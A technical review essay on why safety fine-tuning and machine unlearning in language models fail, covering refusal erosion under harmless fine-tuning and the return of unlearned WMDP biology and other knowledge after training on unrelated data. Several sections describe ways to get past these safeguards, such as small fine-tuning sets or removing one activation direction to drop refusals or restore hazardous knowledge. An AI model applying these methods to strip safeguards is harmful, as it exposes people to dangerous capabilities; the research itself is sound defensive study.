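In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested how fully models return to their earlier state after safety training is reversed. They gave pretrained models some basic instruction training, then trained them on safe answers to harmful requests. Next they trained the models on unsafe answers until the share of safe answers was within half a percentage point of its value before the safe training. If the models had fully returned, they should have predicted the safe training answers no better than they did before training on them.

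After the round trip, the models predicted these answers better than the original model did. For Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of these answers was −1.376 in the original model. After the round trip, it was −1.152 in a model that had received 128 steps of safety training and −1.041 in one that had received 1,024. A typical token was therefore about 1.4 times as probable in the 1,024-step model as in the original, even though the 1,024-step model gave safe answers no more often than at the start. The order was the same for all three random seeds.

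Some of the gap between the original model and the others may arise because only the others received the unsafe training, which covered similar requests. The further rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is harder to explain this way. Huang and colleagues consider the result compatible with elasticity, but they don't think a pull toward pretraining could explain it on its own.

Elasticity is the clearest case of a model actively returning to its earlier state. The evidence shows that fine-tuning on unsafe data can fully restore the model's earlier behavior without fully restoring its output probabilities. It does not establish that fine-tuning on harmless data starts a similar return.

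### Updates that curve into sensitive directions

The loss of refusals is geometrically surprising. A model has billions of weights, but its safety seems to depend on changes along relatively few directions, which an update for an unrelated task should almost always miss. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the first steps of fine-tuning may miss these directions, but that the training path then curves toward them.

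Write θ* for the weights after safety training and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes. Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and write Δu for the amount by which it falls. They assume that the model at θ* already matches the ideal answers exactly. Δu is then the KL divergence between the old and new models. It is zero at θ* and can't be negative, so its first derivative there is zero, and for small changes

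$$\Delta u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta + O(\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3)$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly answer probabilities respond to movement in each direction. The sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. P is the projection onto them, which keeps only the part of a change that lies in those directions.

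If fine-tuning moved n weights by a total distance η in a random direction, the expected loss would be η² Tr(F)/2n, where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. With n in the billions, this is usually tiny. Safety losses are often large, so Springer and colleagues conclude that updates are not random. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ* and ∇g the matrix of its derivatives. They make three assumptions, which they call the alignment instability condition:

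- F has only a few large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
- The initial gradient nearly misses the sensitive directions, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- The change in the gradient along the path does not miss them: ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

They treat training as a continuous motion, dθ/dt = −g(θ), where t corresponds roughly to the learning rate times the number of steps. Differentiating once more gives an acceleration of (∇g)g, so the path begins as

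$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)g + O(t^3)$$

The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, by the second assumption. The next one contributes at least γt²/2, by the third. Putting this distance into the formula for Δu squares it, so the loss of safety should grow at least like γ²t⁴/8 once the t² term dominates. Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by 16. (The main text gives the rate as λγ²t⁴ and the proof gives γ²t⁴. The proof's version is the consistent one, because the definition of γ already includes F.)

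The proof has a gap, though. The formula for Δu leaves out terms of order ‖Δθ‖³, which the proof has to subtract. Because ‖Δθ‖ grows in proportion to t, these terms are of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01, ignoring constants). The lower bound can therefore fall below zero in the range where the approximations are reliable, so the fourth-power law does not follow from the stated assumptions. Assuming that the initial step leaves the model's safe answers exactly unchanged to first order might repair the proof, because the cubic term would then vanish too, but a small ε does not guarantee this.

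The experiments do not test that law either. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, because the necessary second derivatives required too much computation, and they did not plot safety against training time. They found that the curvature of safe answers is concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. They also computed an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is a compressed version of the weight change after fine-tuning. A high score means that the weights moved along sensitive directions.

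With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful examples than for ordinary harmless datasets. The score worked less well on harmless data. Training Llama-3.2-3B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, which He and colleagues had selected for their effect on safety, raised its average harm score from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5, but the overlap score did not clearly separate these examples from the other harmless data. Training Qwen3-1.7B on 100 math problems raised its harm score from 1.24 to 3.42, although the math problems are in the low-overlap group.

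With LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relation. LoRA training on the math problems left Llama's harm score almost unchanged, at 1.10. Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable under their conditions, but this result suggests that those conditions don't always hold.

The curvature account describes erosion. Its formula for Δu gives the same loss for a change and for its exact opposite, so it can't distinguish a return toward pretraining from a move away from it.

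### A weakened link between recognizing harm and refusing

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that this representation no longer controls the output. They call the connection between representation and output "routing". To look for it, they compared their model, whose training included about 10,000 extra refusals, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

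One of their methods, the logit lens, takes the activations after each layer and decodes them as if they came from the last one. This gives every token a score z. At layer ℓ, Guo and colleagues computed the margin

$$m_\ell = \max_{\text{refusal}} z_\ell - \max_{\text{compliance}} z_\ell$$

from the highest-scoring refusal token and the highest-scoring compliance token, at the position where the answer begins. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead. Before the Alpaca training, the margin on harmful requests became positive near the output. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, and the margin stayed negative.

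The refusal signal had evidently survived. This alone does not show that the model still recognizes harm, because the refusal score might also rise somewhat for harmless requests. Comparing the scores for harmful and harmless requests would help settle this.

Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the last layer's output at the start of the answer restored 96.9% of the difference in margin. This result is weaker than it sounds, because after the last layer the network only rescales the activations and converts them into token scores, so copying that layer's output almost determines the result. The smaller effect of copying at earlier layers is more informative. If the fine-tuned model's later layers turn a safe state into a compliant answer, much of the change must lie in those layers.

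After a model was trained on 100 Alpaca examples, further training on ten safety examples was enough to bring its rate of harmful answers down to 0%. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the rate without further training, to 2.1% in the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples but only to 34.9% in the version with 256.

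Guo and colleagues take the effect of the opening phrase as a sign that the model's representations of safety remain intact. The forced openings in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* count against that interpretation, because they worked just as well on models without safety training. The repair with ten examples is better evidence, but it would also need a control in which a model without safety training receives the same ten examples. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, the speed would show only that refusing is easy to teach.

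The routing account mostly describes erosion, but of a connection rather than of the refusal signal itself. It fits well with shallow alignment, which locates the change at the beginning of the answer, while the routing account locates it in the last layers of the network. The logit-lens measurement covers both places at once.

### An equation for how refusals change

Huang and colleagues derive an equation for how one small step of fine-tuning changes the share of aligned answers, S. "Aligned" can mean any property that a judge can check, such as safety. Averaged over requests, training examples and the model's own answers, the change is

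$$\Delta S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_m \pi_m^{+}\pi_m^{-}\,(\text{rebound}_m + \text{drive}_m) + O(\eta^2)$$

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the positions m in an answer. π⁺ₘ is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned, given the tokens before position m, and π⁻ₘ is 1 − π⁺ₘ. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", its outcome is nearly settled, so the product of the two is close to zero and changes to later tokens hardly matter. This is the pattern that shallow alignment describes, and here it follows from the mathematics.

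The two terms are easiest to see when an answer consists of a single token. Let a be the model's distribution over aligned answers, b its distribution over the others, and p the distribution of answers in the training data. A matrix K, the kernel, records how much training on one prediction moves another. Then

$$\text{drive} = (a-b)^{\top}K\,p$$

$$\text{rebound} = -S\,(a-b)^{\top}K\,a + (1-S)\,(b-a)^{\top}K\,b$$

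The driving term is negative and lowers S when the training answers resemble the model's unaligned answers more than its aligned ones. Training answers with no harmful content can still resemble the unaligned ones, for instance by opening the same way.

The rebound term depends on how varied the model's own answers are. If K is the identity matrix, meaning that training on one token has no direct effect on the score of any other, the term becomes −SΣaᵢ² + (1−S)Σbᵢ². Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time and its harmful answers are spread evenly over 100 possibilities. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound term is about −0.95. If it uses ten refusals equally often, the term is about −0.09, a tenth as strong. A model should therefore lose its refusals faster if it always words them the same way.

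Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals written by another model, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles, from poetic to technical. They then fine-tuned the models on either unsafe answers or a cleaned version of Alpaca. With both datasets, models with more uniform refusals lost safety faster, even when compared at equal levels of safety.

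The Alpaca result is the relevant one for harmless data, but the models had already been trained on the same dataset during their initial instruction training. A harmless dataset that was new to them would make a cleaner test.

The rebound term arises because each fine-tuning step lowers the model's current predictions and raises those in the data. Despite its name, it does not pull the model toward an earlier state, because the equation contains no pretraining distribution. In the simplified version, the term reaches zero when SΣaᵢ² equals (1−S)Σbᵢ², which depends on how varied the current answers are and not on past values of S. If the training answers match the model's own predictions exactly, the rebound and driving terms cancel and nothing changes. This agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model lost much less safety when they fine-tuned it on its own answers.

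Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests, and earlier training can leave effects that the refusal rate doesn't show. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior, trained them away from it until their measured behavior returned to its original level, and then trained them toward it again. The more training the models had received the first time, the faster they learned the second time. This happened with safety, with positive and negative film reviews, and with emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one area makes a model behave badly in general.

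The equation therefore covers both the erosion of a behavior and the return of an earlier one. Safe behavior can return quickly, but so can bad behavior that later training seemed to have removed.

The derivation keeps only the first-order effect of each step and assumes that the pattern of interactions in K stays roughly stable. Huang and colleagues expect that stability only in supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether the derivation holds at industrial scale. They could not measure the two terms in a large model, so their experiments check only whether behavior changes in the predicted direction. They suggest that the same mechanism could explain benign relearning, but only of facts learned in fine-tuning and then unlearned with methods that work on token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO. The theory covers neither facts learned in pretraining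 nor the RMU method.

### Is safety sharp or flat before fine-tuning?

In both the curvature and routing accounts, a few directions matter most for safety. Guo and colleagues found that the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. The two accounts differ on how large that curvature is when fine-tuning begins.

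Springer and colleagues assume that λ is large. If it were close to zero, moving the weights along the sensitive directions would reduce safety only slightly. Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training made the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix roughly a hundred times smaller in most layers. On their account, safety is insensitive to small weight changes before fine-tuning and becomes sensitive during it. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue for refusals in one weight matrix of the last layer had grown by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions.

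The way Guo and colleagues measured curvature may explain part of the disagreement. They computed gradients for fixed refusals taken from the extra training set. A model that has learned to give those refusals with near certainty has almost no gradient left on them, so its measured curvature will be low. When fine-tuning makes the same refusals less probable, the gradients grow again. The factor of 11.2 could therefore be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause.

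A better test would use harmful requests the model has not seen and answers sampled from the model itself, as the definition of the Fisher matrix requires. It would also track the eigenvalues at each step. If the last layer becomes sharp before refusals start to fail, that would support the routing account. If safety is already sharp at the first step, the curvature account has the better starting assumption, but it would still need a sound proof of how fast the damage grows.

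## Does unlearned knowledge return after training on unrelated text?

Unlearned knowledge often returns after training on text that doesn't contain it, though the amount varies from nearly all of it in some models to hardly any in others. The earliest experiments used text on the same subject as the forgotten facts. Later ones used text as unrelated as school mathematics. Recovery after unrelated training is better evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, but the usual scores can overstate how much came back.

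### Early results with related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to "jog" the memory of unlearned models with harmless public information. They used gradient ascent and several related methods to make Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearn the WMDP topics. They then picked 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write general background on what each question mentions, at about the level of a public health page on influenza. GPT-4 also removed any passage that answered the question.

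Before and after fine-tuning on this background, the models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the four choices, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after the fine-tuning. When the researchers had used LoRA for the unlearning, fine-tuning raised Zephyr's average from 1.67 to 5.2 for gradient ascent and from 1 to 5.08 for NPO. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 5.92.

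These grades depend a good deal on whether an answer is coherent and on topic. In one example, the unlearned model repeated a meaningless fragment when asked about smart-home security. After fine-tuning, it wrote a general essay about smart homes. The essay got a 6, while the original model's specific answer got a 7. So some of the rise in the average probably comes from the models writing normal prose again.

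The experiment on dangerous knowledge also had no reference model, but Hu and colleagues did use one when testing knowledge they had taught the models themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat until it memorized an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then trained it on general facts about the main characters. The model again continued some passages word for word. A Llama-2 model that had never memorized the excerpt did not improve after training on the same facts. Its overlap with the true text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.145 before and 0.141 after.

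A similar test used TOFU's invented authors. The small model Phi-1.5 unlearned ten of them and was then trained on question-answer pairs that named only one book by each. It could then name other books by 20 to 40% of the authors, depending on how long it was trained. A Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors named no other books after the same training. This is good evidence that the training released knowledge the model still held, although the pairs came from the forget set.

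Training on completely unrelated text did not seem to restore unlearned knowledge. After unlearning by gradient ascent, Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy was 24.67%. Training on related background raised it to 47.79%, but training on gibberish raised it only to 25.05%. However, gibberish is a poor substitute for ordinary unrelated text because it contains so little for a model to learn.

### Ten examples from biology

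Łucki, Wei and colleagues got a larger effect from much less data in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used one Zephyr model unlearned with RMU, another unlearned with NPO, and, for comparison, a third that they trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to refuse questions on the same topics. They fine-tuned each model for three passes over ten examples from the WMDP retain set.

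The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. RMU lowered this to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on the ten examples raised it to 61.6%. The NPO model went from 29.5% to 52.7%, and the DPO model from 27.9% to 57.0%. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

The retain set consists of general biology, so these examples are better described as related text without the forgotten content, although the researchers call them unrelated. They still couldn't have taught the RMU model what it regained. It answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, and ten excerpts of at most 1,024 tokens each can't contain that many answers, especially since they come from papers chosen to exclude the hazardous topics.

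The NPO and DPO results are a little harder to interpret because the models may partly have relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. For these models, the researchers had turned both the forget set and the retain set into multiple-choice questions, so the unlearning made correct choices less probable and the ten examples made them more probable again. The researchers trained the RMU model on plain text, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

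Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's knowledge without fine-tuning. At each layer, they computed the average difference between the RMU model's activations and the original model's on forget-set questions, then removed the activations' component along that direction while the RMU model was running. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, as high as before unlearning. A few directions can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must still have been in the weights. The same procedure reached only 45.1% for NPO.

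### Six models trained on school mathematics

A small project report from August 2026 describes fine-tuning on a dataset much further from biology. It is by one researcher and has not been peer-reviewed. The researcher downloaded six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned each on the GSM8K math problems, and measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions (WMDP-Bio) and on MMLU.

Three of the methods need an introduction. GradDiff is gradient difference. IDK-AP trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set while preserving its other answers. ILU, or invariant LLM unlearning, is an addition to other methods that should make them withstand later fine-tuning. It comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, and adds a penalty to the ordinary unlearning loss:

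$$L_{\text{ILU}} = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\cdot\theta;\,D)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2$$

Here ℓ is the prediction loss on an ordinary dataset D (GSM8K by default), and w is a hypothetical factor that scales the model's output. The penalty is zero when a slight change in w would not change the loss on D. In theory, fine-tuning should then change the model less.

The original Llama scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. The table shows the results for its six unlearned versions, in percent. The fourth column is the gain as a share of the accuracy lost through unlearning.

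| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Share regained | MMLU before → after | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92 | 62.5 → 59.2 | −3.3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61 | 65.3 → 59.4 | −5.9 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59 | 24.9 → 54.7 | +29.8 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48 | 54.6 → 52.8 | −1.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37 | 54.7 → 57.1 | +2.4 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14 | 47.3 → 41.1 | −6.2 |

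The most striking result is for the model unlearned with RMU. After training on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, it answered over 500 more biology questions correctly, while its general knowledge got slightly worse. Reteaching can't explain the gain, because GSM8K contains no virology.

The loss of refusals described earlier doesn't seem to explain why the knowledge returns either. If unlearning had only taught the models to refuse biology questions, switching off refusal should have brought the answers back. The researcher could test this properly only on RMU with ILU, where removing a single direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Biology accuracy did not improve, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Unlearning with IDK-AP had itself cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, and that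 model still did badly on biology.

### Recovery or general repair?

The GradDiff row should be read differently from the others because unlearning had damaged that model almost everywhere. Before fine-tuning, it scored close to chance on both MMLU and WMDP-Bio. Fine-tuning on GSM8K then raised both scores by nearly the same amount, 29.8 points on MMLU and 27.7 on WMDP-Bio.

Mathematics problems can't have taught the model either general knowledge or biology, so at least some of the knowledge that returned must still have been in the weights. It is hard to tell which knowledge, because a model with a decent grasp of ordinary biology can probably answer some WMDP-Bio questions, or at least rule out some of the choices. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the score by many points without recovering any of the facts in the forget set. The only way to find out how many points come from general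 ability is to test a reference model that has the same ability but never learned the targeted material, and nobody has one ready for real biology.

General repair is a much weaker objection to the RMU result, because that model's MMLU score was already 62.5% and then fell. The same is true of the plain NPO result, judging by the scores alone. But the researcher found that both NPO models wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, even though they scored about 55% on MMLU. A multiple-choice score can miss severe damage because the model only has to give the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.

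### Correct letters without correct reasons

The recovery scores have the same weakness, because a model can switch from a wrong letter to the right one without being able to explain why it is right. To see how often this happens, the researcher read explanations that the models wrote for newly correct answers. The researcher did most of this check after a separate intervention that, much like the one used by Łucki and colleagues, removed a direction from the activations instead of changing the weights. That intervention had raised accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for the RMU model and from 34.3% to 57.9% for RMU with ILU.

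In the RMU model, 40% of the sampled explanations supported the newly correct answer, 23% gave it no support, and 37% contradicted it or made no sense. With ILU, 47% supported the answer. A smaller check after the GSM8K training found a similar pattern, but it is less reliable because the researcher knew which condition each answer came from.

The researcher also read explanations for questions that the RMU model had answered correctly both before and after the intervention, and found that only 63% held up. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of cases. Unlearning had evidently damaged the model's ability to explain itself even when it chose the right letter, so the failed explanations don't show that more than half of the recovery is false. The percentages would fit samples of 30 answers, so the difference between 40% and 63% could be chance.

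Lucky guesses account for part of the shortfall. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four choices. Its accuracy is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

An accuracy of 53.9% implies that the model knows the answers to about 39% of the questions (k ≈ 39%) and guesses another 15% correctly. If these guesses are independent of the model's earlier answers, about 29% of its newly correct answers are lucky, and no explanation could properly support them. At 69.5%, the RMU model's score after training on GSM8K, the lucky share would be about 15%. Most of that gain should therefore reflect knowledge, although nobody has checked this with a large blinded sample.

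A model that regains multiple-choice accuracy may still be unable to use the knowledge in written answers, as Hu and colleagues found with RMU in 2024. Fine-tuning on their related text raised Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%, but the average grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original. Most of the answers repeated one token. When the researchers set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before fine-tuning, multiple-choice accuracy was lower, at 40.3%, but the written answers averaged 4.84. RMU's noise had apparently been preventing the model from writing out knowledge it could still partly recall.

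The score before fine-tuning can also be misleading. One of Łucki and colleagues' trial models, trained to refuse biology questions, scored 28.7% with its usual chat formatting in the prompt and 46.8% without it. A researcher who used only the chat format would have thought the knowledge was gone. This may not be typical of unlearning methods, since *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found that changes in answer format generally don't conceal knowledge that remains in unlearned models.

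The best answer to these worries is a test without multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model has to unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Unlearning with NPO lowered a model's score for word-for-word recall of the news articles from 58.40 to 2.53. They then fine-tuned the model on WinoGrande, a set of short puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, and the score rose back to 57.27. The model couldn't have guessed the wording of the articles, and it is hard to see how it could have learned it from the puzzles.

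### Do other experiments agree?

No direct replication of the August 2026 test seems to have appeared, but Wang and colleagues' experiments are close to one. They fine-tuned Zephyr and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K until the models stopped improving at it. They report the share of biology questions answered wrongly, averaged over three points during the training. Converted to accuracy in percent, the results are:

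| Model and method | Before GSM8K | Average during GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 32 | 59 |
| Zephyr, RMU with ILU | 32 | 36 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 48 | 53 |
| Zephyr, NPO with ILU | 44 | 43 |
| Llama, NPO | 27 | 40 |
| Llama, NPO with ILU | 27 | 30 |

The original models scored 64% (Zephyr) and 72% (Llama). RMU again lost most of its effect, and the choice of dataset made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the RMU model separately on news classification, film reviews, pronoun puzzles, logical inference and duplicate questions from Quora, and its average accuracy was 58% or 59% each time. This suggests that the model was not learning biology from the data, since it should not have learned the same amount from six such different datasets.

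The two sources report different results for ILU. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it prevented nearly all of the return, both on GSM8K and on datasets they had not used for the penalty. But in the August 2026 test, Llama with NPO and ILU rose to 44.3%, and RMU with ILU gained 23.8 points. A poor reimplementation can't explain the difference, because both ILU models in that test came from Wang and colleagues' research group. Averaging over the training doesn't explain it either, because Wang and colleagues report that ILU's effect had barely weakened by the end. Different fine-tuning settings might explain it, since the penalty constrains only one scaling factor and fine-tuning can still change the weights in many other ways. Until somebody compares the settings directly, ILU is best regarded as a partial defense.

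By contrast, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models unlearned with RMU-type methods recovered fully after training on a few samples from the forget set or retain set, but that samples of Wikipedia text failed to restore the knowledge. This seems odd given the GSM8K results, since math problems are hardly closer to biology than an encyclopedia is. One possible reason is that RMU normally uses Wikipedia text as its retain set, so training on a little more of it may not change the weights much. The amount of training may also matter, because Wang and colleagues trained for several epochs, while *Beyond Forgetting* used small samples. How much the text has in common with the forgotten facts could matter too.

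Fine-tuning on general instructions can bring back unlearned knowledge. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on Alpaca restored some of the unlearned content on both WMDP and MUSE, and an additional training stage after unlearning reduced how much returned.

### How much depends on the unlearning method?

RMU is consistently the easiest unlearning method to undo. In the three experiments that fine-tuned models on retain-set examples or mathematics and tested them on the WMDP biology questions, RMU models regained 84% to 92% of the accuracy they had lost. NPO models regained 29% to 66%, with the highest figure in the experiment whose fine-tuning data had the same multiple-choice format as the test. Differences between base models and training settings can't easily explain this gap, because RMU models regained more than NPO models in every study that tested both.

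Unlearned knowledge may return because of the kind of change that RMU makes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measures how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.05% on forget-set text, 6.04% on text from the same fields covering knowledge the model was supposed to keep, and only 0.24% on general text. This suggests that RMU blocks a whole subject and leaves the individual facts in place. If fine-tuning disturbs the block, many facts could return together.

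IDK-AP regained the least, 14%, and intervening on its activations didn't do much better, with an accuracy of 42.1%. But this model had also lost a lot of general ability, and fine-tuning on GSM8K lowered its MMLU score further, to 41.1%. The damaged model may have retained some of the biology it still got wrong but been unable to use it. It would be premature to say that IDK-AP had deleted the facts, and its low score is a reason to test the method with other data and gentler training.

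## What must the training text share with the forgotten facts?

Training on school mathematics restored unlearned biology, so the new text need not be about the forgotten subject. But some texts restore much more than others, and researchers disagree about whether this depends on how close the text's topic is to the forgotten facts or how closely its sentences resemble the forgotten ones in form. The answer matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Yoon and colleagues point out that such a company could reject training data about a forgotten person, but would struggle to spot harmless data that merely has the same sentence structure.

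### The case for topic

Hu and colleagues based their 2024 experiments on the idea that text correlated with the forgotten material can bring it back. In one, they took a Llama-2 model that had unlearned Harry Potter and retrained it on excerpts from the novels, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". Before the retraining, the model named "Emily" as the character who campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterwards it named Hermione Granger again. This kind of retraining succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been brief, and less often when it had gone on longer. But the excerpts shared both a style and a topic with the forgotten text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

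Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested the role of topic more systematically for BLUR, a benchmark of how well unlearning holds up when harmless material overlaps with forgotten material. They used the Harry Potter test, WMDP and RWKU, which asks about 200 famous people known to models from pretraining. For each, they prepared text of high, middle and low relevance. For WMDP, the high-relevance text was background passages on some of the test questions, the middle was general college biology, and the low was "Lorem ipsum" filler. For RWKU, the high-relevance text was passages on films and celebrities loosely related to the forgotten people, the middle was about car brands, and the low was the same filler.

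They measured recovery with ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the new answer and the original model's answer, divided by the length of the original model's answer. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested SCRUB, which alternates between steps that keep the model's predictions close to the original's on the retain set and steps that push them away from the original's on the forget set.

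| Test and method | Unlearned | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
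| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

On Harry Potter and WMDP, closer topics always gave higher scores. The pattern was less consistent on RWKU, where text about cars worked about as well as text about celebrities, and slightly better after NPO, even though cars are almost as unrelated to Stephen King as Lorem ipsum is. Lorem ipsum lowered all three scores.

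ROUGE-L is also a flawed measure because it counts a match on "the" as much as a match on the name of a toxin. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the model's answers had a perplexity (how improbable a text is under the original model) of 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model's own answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model writing normal prose again, as in the 2024 experiments.

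### Equal training budgets

Yoon and colleagues (ICLR 2026) think the ordering in BLUR comes largely from unequal amounts of training. Each model trained for one pass over its relearning set, so models with larger sets received more weight updates. With batches of 16, for instance, one pass over 20 paragraphs of filler takes only two steps if each paragraph counts as one example. Recovery also rises and falls during training. With NPO on WMDP, the middle set overtook the high one after two steps, so the ranking depended on when one measured recovery.

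They therefore reran the tests with the same number of steps for every set: 9 for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for RWKU. They measured recovery after each step and reported the highest value reached. Most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. The middle set often did nearly as well as the high one, and on Harry Potter even Lorem ipsum did about as well as the others.

Equalizing the steps was right, but reporting the best step can inflate the score. Suppose the training has no effect and the score fluctuates independently around a fixed value with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 4 measurements will be about 1.0σ above that value, the best of 9 about 1.5σ, and the best of 30 about 2.0σ. Successive steps of one training run aren't independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Still, the Harry Potter test, where filler looked so effective, also had the most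 measurements to choose from.

The rerun is therefore good evidence that BLUR overstated how much topic matters, but much weaker evidence that filler restores knowledge. A cleaner test would use one set of questions to choose the stopping step and another to measure the score.

### Same authors or same questions?

Yoon and colleagues used TOFU's questions about invented authors to compare topic and form directly. The questions are uniform, so their form is easy to vary. Hu, Kale and colleagues had left TOFU out of their relearning test because they found it hard to define degrees of relevance for fictitious facts.

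They started from a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had learned about all 200 authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. The target questions ask for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One of the answers is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets:

- The same-topic set has the other questions about the forgotten authors, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"
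- The same-form set also asks for full names, but those of authors the model was meant to remember, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa from Taipei.

They measured the resemblance in form with an edit distance. For two strings s₁ and s₂, let d be the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity is

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

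where |s| is the number of characters in s, including spaces. Take "Ann is a poet" and "Bob is a poet". Each has 13 characters, and three substitutions turn "Ann" into "Bob", so the similarity is 1 − 3/13, or about 0.77. "Ann writes verse" is closer in meaning to the first sentence, but it takes nine edits to get there and the longer string has 16 characters, so the similarity is only 0.44.

The same-form set was more similar to the target questions than the same-topic set, with average scores over all pairs of sentences of 0.4513 and 0.2349. The score is crude because a difference in length alone lowers it, but two measures based on grammar also ranked the same-form set higher. It scored 0.64 against 0.34 for sequences of parts of speech, and 0.50 against 0.15 for parse trees.

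A target question counted as recovered only if the model's answer contained the author's full name exactly. These are the percentages in the runs for which Yoon and colleagues give exact figures:

| Fine-tuning steps | Same topic | Same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 |

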